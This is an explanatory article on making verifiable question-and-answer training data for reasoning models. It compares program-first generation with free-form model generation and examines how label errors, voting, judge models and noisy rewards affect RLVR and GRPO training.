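# Program-First Training Data for Reasoning Models, Compared with Free-Form Generation

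## Two ways to make question-and-answer training data

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem at length in text before answering. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert traces these models to OpenAI's o1 of September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, after which the rest of the industry adopted the training method. This method needs a very large number of questions whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics, programming and science. People wrote the early questions, but much of the current data is synthetic, and developers make it in two main ways. In free-form generation, a language model writes both the question and the answer in prose. In program-first generation, developers run a program on chosen inputs, take its output as the answer, and then use a template or a language model to word the question.

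In a dataset, examples from the two methods look the same, each a question with an answer attached. They differ in where the answer came from, which matters because of how training uses the answer.

### What training does with an answer

A question's label is the answer stored with it and treated as correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model a question with a finished reply, usually a worked solution that ends in the label, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more probable. Developers normally make one or two passes over the data. The replies may come from people or from a stronger reasoning model, in which case the practice is called distillation.

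Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) never shows the model the label. In the training loop described in *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a question Q and produces several attempts a₁, …, a_G. A verifier V, a piece of code, returns 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other, so the reward for attempt i is rᵢ = V(aᵢ). A parameter update then makes the rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely. In Lambert's example, the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A text-matching rule extracts the number the model has boxed at the end of its reply and compares it with 77. The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. For programming questions, the verifier runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small cases with known outputs.

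A verifier can check a reply against rules as well as compare it with one stored answer. If the task is to order a list of jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, many orders may be right, and a rule check accepts all of them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert and his co-workers had first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. He explains that it also covers tasks that have a check but no single true answer.

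Lambert adds that RLVR may train on the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. A mistake in a label or verifier can therefore mistrain the model many times.

### Why human-written problems run short

A question is usable for RLVR only if code can judge the reply, which excludes much of what people write. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) lists theorem proving and medical diagnosis among the subjects that developers typically throw out for this reason. The remaining questions are expensive to write and cover a narrow range of subjects. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) describes costly human curation and scraping the internet as neither sustainable nor reliable in the long run.

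The supply of useful questions also shrinks as models improve. A question teaches a model something under RLVR only while the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. If every attempt earns the same reward, no attempt stands out as the one to reinforce. This effect appeared in the larger *Tulu 3* models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the 70-billion model stayed at 93.5%. The team dropped GSM8K from the 405-billion model's RLVR data because earlier training stages had already taken the model as far as that set could. Training on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, still helped, adding more than five points in 25 steps.

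Lu and colleagues measured how much of its training set a model had used up. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR and tested it on the 136,000 problems in its training mix. Only about a quarter still produced a mixture of successes and failures. This result calls for some caution, because a model trained for so long on a set of problems will naturally have used up many of them, and the same team was presenting a replacement set of 0.7 million multiple-choice questions made by hiding passages of existing text. But more training on the old mix brought almost no further gain, and a stronger 4-billion-parameter model levelled off or got worse on it after only 300 steps, which suggests that better models use up a fixed set faster.

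Synthetic questions are the obvious answer to a shortage of this kind. It is less obvious who, or what, should supply the labels.

### Free-form generation, step by step

The free-form pipeline has four steps.

1. A developer writes a prompt that gives a language model a topic, a few sample questions or a source passage, and asks for a new problem.
2. The model writes the question.
3. The same model, or another one, solves the question in prose, and its final answer becomes the label.
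4. A filter discards items that look bad. It may be a second model that scores each item, or a rule that keeps a question only when repeated solutions agree.

Developers have varied the prompt widely. He and colleagues cite one system that has a model repeatedly mutate existing mathematics problems, and another that prompts a model with retrieved passages to get questions in many subjects. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as a cycle of generating, evaluating, filtering and refining.

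Free-form generation works for any subject a model can write about, produces questions that read naturally, and doesn't require anyone to write a solver. Its weak point is the third step, where the label is right only if a model solved the problem correctly, and the problems most worth training on are the ones models often get wrong. The filter helps, but a language model used as the filter brings in its biases, as Zhang and colleagues warn.

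### Program-first generation, step by step

Here the answer exists before the question does.

1. Someone writes a program that fixes a kind of problem and a way to solve it. The author may be a person or, as in *RESYN*, a language model.
2. The program draws inputs, usually at random and within limits that set the difficulty.
3. The computer runs the solver on those inputs, and the output becomes the label.
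4. A template or a language model turns the program and its inputs into a question in ordinary language. This is the wording step.
5. Checks remove questions that have no single answer, near-duplicates, and items that are far too easy or too hard.

An environment is a program that generates many problems of one kind, together with a solver or verifier for them. Each problem it generates is an instance. *TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which built 520 environments for questions about images, gives a very small example in which the problem is to find the third angle of a triangle from the other two. The program randomly picks 55° and 70°, computes 180 − 55 − 70 = 55, draws the triangle with the third corner marked "x", and picks the question's wording from a small pool of paraphrases. Because the program computes the answer before it draws the picture, the verifier doesn't need to process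 the picture.

The resulting reward, which Yang and colleagues call exact, is exact with respect to the program. If the solver has a bug, every instance inherits it. If the wording step changes the problem, the label will be the correct answer to the original problem, not the reworded one. Free-form generation has no exact counterpart to this wording error, because there the model answers the question as written.

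In an intermediate method, a model writes a question in prose and then writes code to compute the answer. Running the code prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the method is not program-first, because the question comes before the code and the model can misinterpret the question when it writes the code.

### One grid, two labels

One of the environments in *RESYN* asks for the cheapest route across a grid of numbers. Its generator takes a difficulty level, adds two to get the side of the grid, and fills each cell with a random whole number from 1 to 9. At level 2 He and colleagues show this instance:

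```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The route starts at the top left, ends at the bottom right and may move only right or down. Its cost is the sum of the cells it passes through, including both ends. There are 20 such routes, so a patient person could try them all. The environment's solver uses dynamic programming, which means that it solves small versions of the problem first and builds the large one out of them. For each cell it works out the cheapest cost of getting there: the cell's own number plus the smaller of the totals directly above and directly to the left. Filled in from the top left, the totals are:

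```
 2  9 12 13
 7  8 16 17
10 14 16 25
11 15 22 24
```

The second cell of the second row, for instance, is 1 plus the smaller of 9 and 7, or 8. The last cell is 2 plus the smaller of 25 and 22, so the smallest total for any route is 24. Tracing the choices backwards gives the route 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2, which goes down the left edge and then along the bottom.

Suppose that a solver, human or machine, works the problem in prose and always moves to the neighbour with the smaller number. From 2 it goes down to 5 rather than right to 7. From 5 it goes right to 1, then to 6, 2, 7 and 2, for a total of 25. The mistake is hard to see because the route is legal, the addition is correct, and each step has a sensible reason. But the 1 in the second row leads to an area of larger numbers, which a method that looks only one step ahead cannot detect.

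If 25 becomes the label, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the short-sighted method, and RLVR gives no reward to an attempt that finds 24. Someone skimming the dataset probably wouldn't notice the error. In the program-first pipeline, the label comes from the table of totals, and the verifier in *RESYN* extracts the number from the model's reply and compares it with the solver's result.

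A wording error could make the label for the same grid wrong. The template in *RESYN* includes the rule about moving only right or down. If a language model rewrote the question as a story and dropped that rule, the computed label would still be 24, but a reader might reasonably allow diagonal steps and find the route 2, 1, 2, 2, which costs only 7. If the question asked for the route instead of its cost, checking against a single stored route would work on this grid, where only one route costs 24. On grids where two routes tie, it could mark a correct reply as wrong. A verifier avoids this problem by adding up the cells of whatever route the model proposes and comparing the sum with the minimum.

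### Where the program-first method came from

Program-first generation is about ten years older than its use on reasoning models. A close ancestor is OVERNIGHT, a 2015 method for making data to train software that translates questions into formal queries. According to *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* (2019), a grammar generated the queries along with stiff phrases such as "paper that has the largest publication year", and crowd workers rewrote these as something a person might ask. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) had the computer find the answers too. Their nearly one million questions concern computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. For each question they chose one of 90 families, filled in its blanks, ran the resulting program on a record of the scene, and put the question into words with a text template.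 They also searched for values that avoided questions with no single correct answer, such as the colour of "the cube to the right of the sphere" in a scene with several such cubes. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to school mathematics in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, generating two million training questions for each type of problem. For most types they picked the answer first and worked backwards to a question, because two linear equations with random coefficients rarely have whole-number solutions. They had considered crowdsourcing, which would have given more varied language, but generation gave them scale, control over difficulty and better guarantees of correctness. They accepted that models trained on uniform phrasing would probably do badly on real exams.

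For questions about databases, the programs can be written in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. *Question Generation from SQL Queries Improves Neural Semantic Parsing* (2018) showed that questions generated by machine from SQL queries could replace some of the human-labelled examples needed to train software that translates questions into SQL. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TAPEX*, synthesised queries automatically, ran them, and trained a model to predict the outputs, but the model saw only the queries and no English questions. Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *OmniTab*, added the questions. They trained BART, an early language model, to rewrite each executed query from *TAPEX* as an English question, and kept the executed result as the answer. They started from queries because, they argued, a complicated query is easier to generate than a complicated question, since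 queries follow a fixed syntax. They also checked each candidate wording by measuring how likely a question-answering model was to reach the executed answer from it. *OmniTab* therefore already had the full program-first pipeline, with a language model writing the questions. Recent work has mostly used a wider range of programs and freer wording. The pipeline in *The Imitation Game* (2026), for example, starts from competitive-programming code and wraps each problem in a story whose background comes from ordinary text. It builds the written reasoning from the code's execution traces, which record intermediate values as the program runs.

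## Where free-form generation goes wrong

In free-form generation, the writer model has to invent a problem that has an answer, solve it, write out valid reasoning, and pick problems worth training on. It can fail at any of these tasks, and the failure is rarely visible in the finished item.

### Wrong answers to sound questions

*MathClean* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out bad mathematics questions and answers written by other models. One question asks how many triangles with positive area have their corners at points (x, y), where x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 5. There are 2,300 ways to choose three of these 25 points, but a solver has to subtract the sets that lie on a straight line. The dataset's solution lists five rows, five columns and two long diagonals, miscounts these as 10 lines, and subtracts ten sets of three points for each, giving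 2,300 − 100 = 2,200.

Five rows, five columns and two diagonals make 12 lines, each with 10 sets of three points, so the solution should at least have subtracted 120. That would give 2,180, which is still wrong because the solution misses the shorter diagonals and the lines at other slopes, such as the one through (1, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3). Altogether, 152 sets of three points lie on a line, so the right answer is 2,148.

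Human annotators sorted the 610 wrong answers in the dataset by cause. In 52% of them, the method was faulty or missed some cases. Another 38% had calculation errors, and the remaining 10% were incomplete or badly expressed.

### Questions with no right answer

A writer model can also produce an ill-posed question and answer it anyway. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a square plot of land with an area of −325 square metres. A model that ignores the minus sign gets about 72 metres, which looks like a good label.

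Other contradictions appear only when someone works through the mathematics. One question in *MathClean* describes a quadrilateral ABCD with AB = 8, BC = 4, CD = DA = 10, an angle of 60° at D, and an angle BAC of either 30° or 45°. The task is to find a + b + c, given that the area is √a + b√c. Triangle CDA has two sides of 10 with 60° between them, so it is equilateral and AC is also 10. Triangle ABC therefore has sides of 8, 4 and 10, and by the law of cosines the angle BAC is about 22°, so no such quadrilateral exists.

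The question still has a plausible answer, 259, which a solver can reach by ignoring the stated angle, since the area is then √231 + 25√3 and 231 + 25 + 3 = 259. A solver that takes the angle as 30° gets an area of 20 for triangle ABC, but the side lengths give about 15. Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to check whether the question was sound, and it passed the question. Its output included a calculation of where the corners lay and an assertion that the angle could be 30° or 45°.

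### Right answers with unsound working

Suppose a question asks for the simplest form of 16/64, and the solution cancels the sixes to get 1/4. The final answer is correct, so a check on it accepts the item. The item would do no harm in RLVR, because the model being trained never sees the solution, but supervised fine-tuning on it would teach the model to cancel digits.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* that distillation pipelines commonly treat the reasoning as sound whenever the answer is right. Some solutions add nothing to the question, and others reach the right answer despite a logical flaw. Their data came from GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how often this happens now. But checking only the answer can't catch these problems, however good the model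 is.

One remedy is to give a training example less weight when the student model assigns a low probability to the working or the answer, or a much lower probability to one than to the other. This needs no extra checker, but it also reduces the weight of sound solutions that are merely unfamiliar to the student.

### Drift towards easy questions

A generated question can be correct but too easy to teach a model anything. In *Loong*, Huang, Rishabh and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a few physics questions from a human-vetted set and asked it for new ones in the same style. GPT-4.1-mini then answered 92.0% of the new questions correctly, compared with 71.8% of the vetted ones. DeepSeek-R1, from another developer, scored 93.2% on the new questions and 77.4% on the vetted ones. The new questions were therefore easier in general, not just for the model that wrote them.

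Prompting the model to mutate the questions into more complex ones reversed the effect, and the two scores fell to 62.0% and 70.3%. Some of the drop may come from wrong labels rather than harder questions, because the reference answers came from code that GPT-4.1-mini wrote itself, and a judge model rejected 29.8% of the physics items made with this prompt.

The drift can persist even when training pushes against it. *SynCo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a question writer alongside a solver, both starting from the 2025 model Qwen3-8B, and rewarded the writer for questions that the solver got right on some attempts and wrong on others. In the first tenth of the run, the solver got 34.4% of the questions right on every attempt. By the last tenth, that share had risen to 59.9%, while questions with mixed results had fallen from 31.3% to 9.5%. Over the whole run, only 16.2% of 2,940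 verified questions gave mixed results. The solver's improvement during the run explains part of the change, but the writer's questions did not keep pace with it, although they scored higher for novelty at the end than at the beginning.

The writer also couldn't predict which questions would be useful. It estimated the difficulty of each one, but the solver had mixed results on 16.8% of the questions rated learnable and 16.0% of those rated harder. In the last tenth, the solver failed every attempt on about 31% of the questions. Some of these were presumably too hard and others may have had wrong labels, but the solver's results alone aren't enough to tell which.

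### The writer's ability sets the limit

These failures all occur because a training item can be no better than the model's own attempt at the problem. If the model solves a question with probability p, a label taken from one attempt is wrong with probability 1 − p.

Labeling errors are a problem for RLVR because it needs questions at the edge of the student model's ability. If the model writing the questions and answers is no better than the student, a question that the student solves half the time gets a wrong label half the time. A stronger writer reduces the problem, and most distillation depends on having one, but a developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use. Better models label questions of a given difficulty more accurately, but developers keep moving to harder questions, where the labels are again unreliable.

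A model's ability to solve problems also limits the quality of the questions it writes. To notice that the quadrilateral can't exist, the model has to find the angle, which is most of the work of solving the problem.

The errors are also systematic. A model tends to make the same mistake each time it meets the same kind of problem, and other models tend to make it too. In *MathClean*'s triangle question, rows, columns and long diagonals are the lines that come to mind first, and any solver that considers only those will overcount. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the overlap between models' errors on multiple-choice tests. On one test, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would have picked the same one a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and when two closely related Llama models were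 both wrong, they picked the same option 97% of the time. Overlap was higher between models from the same developer. It was also higher between more accurate models, which suggests that as models improve, a larger proportion of their remaining errors are shared.

### How often it happens

The error rate in free-form data varies with the model that wrote it, the difficulty of the questions and any filtering done before the errors were counted. The best-known figures also come from datasets deliberately built to contain errors.

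*MathClean* has two parts. For the first, Liang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, to write questions with particular defects, such as a missing condition or a contradiction. They paired 2,000 of these with 2,000 sound questions, so the 50% error rate is a design choice. The second part has 2,000 answers to sound questions, written by four 2024 models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters and the largest two with 72 billion. Of these answers, 30.5% are wrong, with error rates of 20.4% on questions derived from grade-school problems and 37.3% on those derived from competition problems. Liang and colleagues chose models of very different ability to collect a wide range of errors, and they filtered the items afterwards, so 30.5% is not the error rate a developer using a good model would have seen. The gap between easy and hard questions is probably more informative than the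 average.

Shen and colleagues measured how often models write flawed questions. They had four models, from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B up to GPT-4o and o3-mini, write 10,000 questions modelled on an existing mathematics collection. Experts then labelled a selection, and 848 of the final 2,147 questions (39.5%) were flawed. The most common defect was contradictory conditions, with 300 cases. The 39.5% overstates how often the models write flawed questions, because a filter had first raised the share of suspected failures in the selection to save expert time. For the raw output of stronger models such as GPT-4o, Shen and colleagues put the share of flawed questions at under 30%, a loose upper bound, but one that describes unselected data from a capable model of 2024.

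Newer models do much better on a narrower task. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked four open models to write 20 statements about each of 100 small tables, such as "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its statements, without seeing the values in the table, and the functions were then run on the table. Human annotators checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

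| Writer model | Released | True according to the code | True according to annotators (30 tables) | Code and annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 48.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 71.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 87.3% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B used only columns and values that were in the tables, but about half of its statements were false because it counted or compared wrongly. The code that checked the statements also made mistakes. Of its 211 disagreements with the annotators, 172 were true statements that the code had rejected, in some cases because it treated "most" as "all". In at least eight cases the function reported that no row broke the rule but still returned "false". The tables had only 15 rows, and a statement about a table is simpler than a problem that takes many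 steps, so the error rate on harder material is likely to be higher than even the best model's 3.5%.

The closest evidence for models released in 2026 concerns questions they took from existing texts. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 extract open problems from mathematics papers and web pages and restate them as self-contained questions. In a sample of 500, GPT-5.5 judged only 67.2% of its own restatements to be self-contained. Claude Opus 4.7 then reread the sources and rewrote the questions, which raised the figure to 94.2%. Mathematics PhD students reviewed 138 of the rewritten questions and reported that 3.6% had defects that could mislead or block a reader.

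Son and colleagues used two open 2025 models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B, to write solutions, but two 2026 judges rated only 4.3% and 3.7% of a sample as correct. GPT-OSS-120B is the same model that got 96.5% of its table statements right. None of these studies covers questions and answers that a 2026 frontier model wrote from scratch, so the current accuracy of the most capable models is uncertain.

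### Voting

The usual way to fix a doubtful label is to solve the question several times and keep the most common answer. If three solvers each get 80% of questions right and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. A majority of the three is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time.

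The gain comes from the solvers making independent errors. If all three always fail on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answers, the vote is right 80% of the time, and the two extra solvers only add computation. Suppose instead that all three give the same wrong answer on 15% of questions and err independently on the rest. To average 80%, each solver must get 94.1% of the remaining questions right. The majority is then right on 99.0% of those and on 84.2% overall, so tripling the computation adds about four points, compared with nearly ten if all errors were independent.

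A majority vote among models can do worse than the best model alone. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote counted every model equally, and the weaker ones tended to make the same mistakes. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this problem because they offer only a few wrong answers. On open questions with numerical answers, careless errors produce many different numbers, so a wrong answer can win the vote only when models share a misconception.

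Instead of taking a majority vote, developers can keep a question only when every solver agrees. With three independent solvers that are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so the surviving labels are more than 98% correct. But the filter discards about half the questions, mostly hard ones. If each solver has a 95% chance on an easy question and a 50% chance on a hard one, 85.7% of the easy questions get three right answers, against 12.5% of the hard ones. A pool that was half hard ends up about 13% hard. If the solvers are three attempts by the student model itself, the filter discards every question on which those attempts disagreed, which are the questions the student could have learned from through RLVR.

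The hard questions that pass the filter also have the least reliable labels. Suppose a question has a tempting mistake, so each solver answers correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong number 50% of the time. Three independent solvers would all give the right answer with probability 0.027 and that wrong number with probability 0.125. About 82% of such questions that pass the filter would therefore have wrong labels.

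### Judge models

A judge model reads the finished item and decides whether it is sound. *MathClean* tests such judges. Half of its questions are flawed, and the best judge classified 77.0% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the answers to the easier questions, 79.6% are correct, so a judge that approved everything would score 79.6%. Only three of the 16 language models did better. On the answers to the harder questions, approving everything would score 62.8%, and the best judges reached 77.3%. All of these judges date from 2024 and early 2025.

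Stronger judges still disagree about hard material. Son and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, each assess 1,000 solutions from an NVIDIA training set. Fable rated 92.3% of them correct and Sol 77.8%. Much of the gap is because Sol was stricter, rating 16.4% of solutions "partial" compared with Fable's 5.7%. Even so, filtering with Sol will produce a noticeably different dataset from filtering with Fable.

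Shen and colleagues tried to make judging easier by dividing it into steps. Their method, MathQ-Verify, checks only the question and leaves the answer aside:

1. It removes items that are not really questions, or that give away the answer.
2. It removes errors of language and formatting.
3. It splits the question into separate conditions and tests each one against mathematical definitions. The plot with a negative area fails here.
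4. It looks for conditions that contradict one another, as in the quadrilateral.
5. It asks whether the conditions are enough to determine what the question wants.

The steps raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 73.3% to 79.2%, but a small mathematics model did worse with them, apparently because it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek-R1, judging alone, kept 68.9% of the sound questions, and 13.3% of the questions it kept were flawed. Requiring five models to all approve a question lowered the flawed share to 7.6%, but kept only 50.8% of the sound questions.

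Those shares depend on the test set, which has more flawed questions than ordinary data. R1 let through 137 of the 848 flawed questions, or 16.2%. In a pool where 30% of questions are flawed, the same error rates would leave about 9% flawed after filtering, and the five-model rule would leave about 5%. Checking questions does have one advantage over comparing answers. Shen and colleagues found that the mix of subjects and difficulty levels after filtering stayed close to that of all the sound questions, possibly because a judge can often assess a question without fully solving it.

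### Checking a free answer against later code

*Loong* starts from the intermediate method, in which a model writes a question and then code to answer it. A model also solves the same question in prose, and the item passes if the two answers agree. A program is less likely than a second prose attempt to repeat a mistake in the prose solution. Huang and colleagues argue that the two approaches are so different that they will rarely agree on a wrong answer, but they don't measure how often this happens.

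Checking a program's answer against a prose solution can miss a flawed question because both start from the same text. For the impossible quadrilateral, a program that computes the area from the four sides and the 60° angle returns 259, and so does a prose solution that ignores the other angle. The answers match and the item passes, although the question is contradictory. The same can happen with an ambiguous question if the program and the prose solution interpret it the same way, which is likely when one model writes both.

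The experiment tested a simpler version, in which DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each question made sense and whether the code answered it. When GPT-4.1-mini imitated example questions, 92.6% of the logic items and 93.9% of the physics items ran and won the judge's approval. When it made the physics questions more complex, only 56.2% did, and in logic 55.0% of the programs written for the more complex questions failed to run. These rates reflect the judge's approval, not measured correctness. The check also favoured imitation, the simplest prompting method, which produced easy physics questions that models already solved more than 90% of the time.

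Huang and colleagues built one part of their vetted starting set in the reverse order, beginning with code examples from the documentation of networkx, a software library for analysing networks. They had GPT-4o-mini turn each example into a question about its output, such as whether every point in a given four-point network has exactly three connections. People then checked all 178 questions.

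## What wrong labels do to training

Filters leave some wrong labels in free-form data, and the damage depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce every stored answer, right or wrong. In RLVR, a label only determines which of the model's own attempts earn a reward.

### One wrong label in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common RLVR algorithm. It turns each attempt's reward rᵢ into an advantage by comparing it with the rewards of the whole group of attempts at the same question:

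Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strong this effect is.

In the grid problem, the correct answer is 24, but the short-sighted method gives 25. Suppose a free-form pipeline has stored 25 as the label. The model makes eight attempts, and five give 24, two give 25 and one gives 27. The two that match the label earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for the two rewarded attempts and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for the other six.

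| Answer | Attempts | Advantage if the label is 24 | Advantage if the label is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 25 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 27 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The wrong label reverses the direction of the update for seven of the eight attempts. Attempts that match the label are also reinforced more strongly when fewer of them match. If only one of the eight had answered 25, its advantage would have been +2.65.

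If no attempt gives the wrong label, 25, as its answer, all the rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from the question and the computation spent on the attempts is wasted. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label inactive. They call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it, and an active label trains the model to make the mistake.

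### Reports of small losses

Two 2025 studies suggested that RLVR tolerates many incorrect rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. Before training, the model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a 500-question test. Its best score was 75.85% with accurate rewards and 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the problems. Training collapsed when 50% were reversed.

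A short calculation explains both results. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong attempts and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. A right attempt then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so right attempts earn J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, shows that J scales the learning signal in GRPO when errors depend only on whether the attempt was right. Reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 0.2, a weak signal that still favors right attempts. At 50%, J is zero and the rewards no longer distinguish right attempts from wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, develops a theory of when such noise only slows learning and when it reverses it.

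A wrong label behaves differently from a random reversal. The verifier rejects every right attempt at the mislabelled question, so ρ⁻ = 1 and J = −ρ⁺, which is never positive. The average J over a dataset can still be positive because the correctly labelled questions outweigh the others. When Lv and colleagues reversed a question's rewards, every wrong answer earned the same reward, whereas a wrong label rewards one particular mistake each time the question comes up.

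In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong labels. To get these labels, they had the model answer each training question 64 times, took the most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. The model's MATH-500 score started at 49.4% and rose by 24.1 points with the wrong labels, 29.1 points with correct labels, and 21.4 points with rewards assigned by a coin flip.

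When a coin flip decides the rewards, any gains can't come from the labels. Shao and colleagues trace them to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a probability. With random rewards, the limit works unevenly and strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a useful habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and the share of its replies that did so rose from 65% to more than 90%. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the same rewards or got worse. The Llama models and the base version of OLMo2-7B never wrote code in their replies. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B did so 98% of the time, but it was right in only 21% of those replies, compared with 40% of the replies without code. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that with simpler algorithms, random rewards did not change accuracy.

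MATH-500 is therefore a poor measure of what labels teach this model, since better habits alone can raise the model's score by 20 points. On the 2025 AIME, a contest held after the models' training data ended, correct labels clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

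### Wrong labels that were right

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had taken to be wrong. Eight of the 20 labels in their first sample were right. Some questions had several valid answers, but the dataset stored only one. In other cases, the software that compared answers did not recognise the same value in a different form.

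To clean the whole set, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each question and removed the questions whose labels matched any of them. They checked for matches first with a symbolic checker and then with GPT-5 as a judge. A mistake by GPT-5 Pro at this stage does little harm, because it only removes a question that could have stayed. They removed 16.4% of the questions and kept 12,769. They also inspected 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no errors.

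Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong labels. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another contest. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its replies also became shorter, and on AIME their average length fell from 1,343 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 932.

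The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Training on wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered MATH-500 scores by 5.0 points for Shao and colleagues and 9.0 for Zhu and Kang. Both figures describe data in which every label is supposed to be wrong, which no developer would knowingly use. Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct labels, and with 10% wrong the loss was about 1.5 points. This figure is more useful for free-form data, since the question filters described earlier might leave 5% to 9% of questions flawed. The loss is modest, but they found no level of noise low enough to be harmless.

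Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO, including some designed to cope with noise. With half the labels wrong, all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct labels. One, policy gradient with forward correction, adjusts the rewards for a known error rate. It failed even with the true rate. The correction assumes that errors are random, but whether a label is wrong depends on the question.

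### Human errors in database questions

Zhu and Kang looked for the same effect in errors people made. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. During training, the verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and gives a reward if the results match. They drew 600 items at random from the training set. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked each one, and a third person settled two disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

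They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, once on the original 600 items and once on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a separate set of 498 questions, 161 of which had also needed correction. The models trained on the original items were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate.

This experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the one with mathematics labels, because nobody introduced the errors on purpose. However, its error rate is very high, and each model made ten passes over the same 600 items, so it trained on each wrong query ten times. The experiment doesn't show how much a 5% error rate in a large set would harm training.

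In BIRD, a label is the correct output of a reference query, but the label is still wrong if the query does not answer the question paired with it. Program-first data has the same mismatch when the question is worded incorrectly, and a verifier that runs the program cannot detect it.

### Errors the model already favours

Zhu and Kang attribute the losses in mathematics to a confirmation loop. The wrong labels were the model's own most common answers, so the model could match them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, was 9% lower on average, which indicates that it also settled on its answers sooner.

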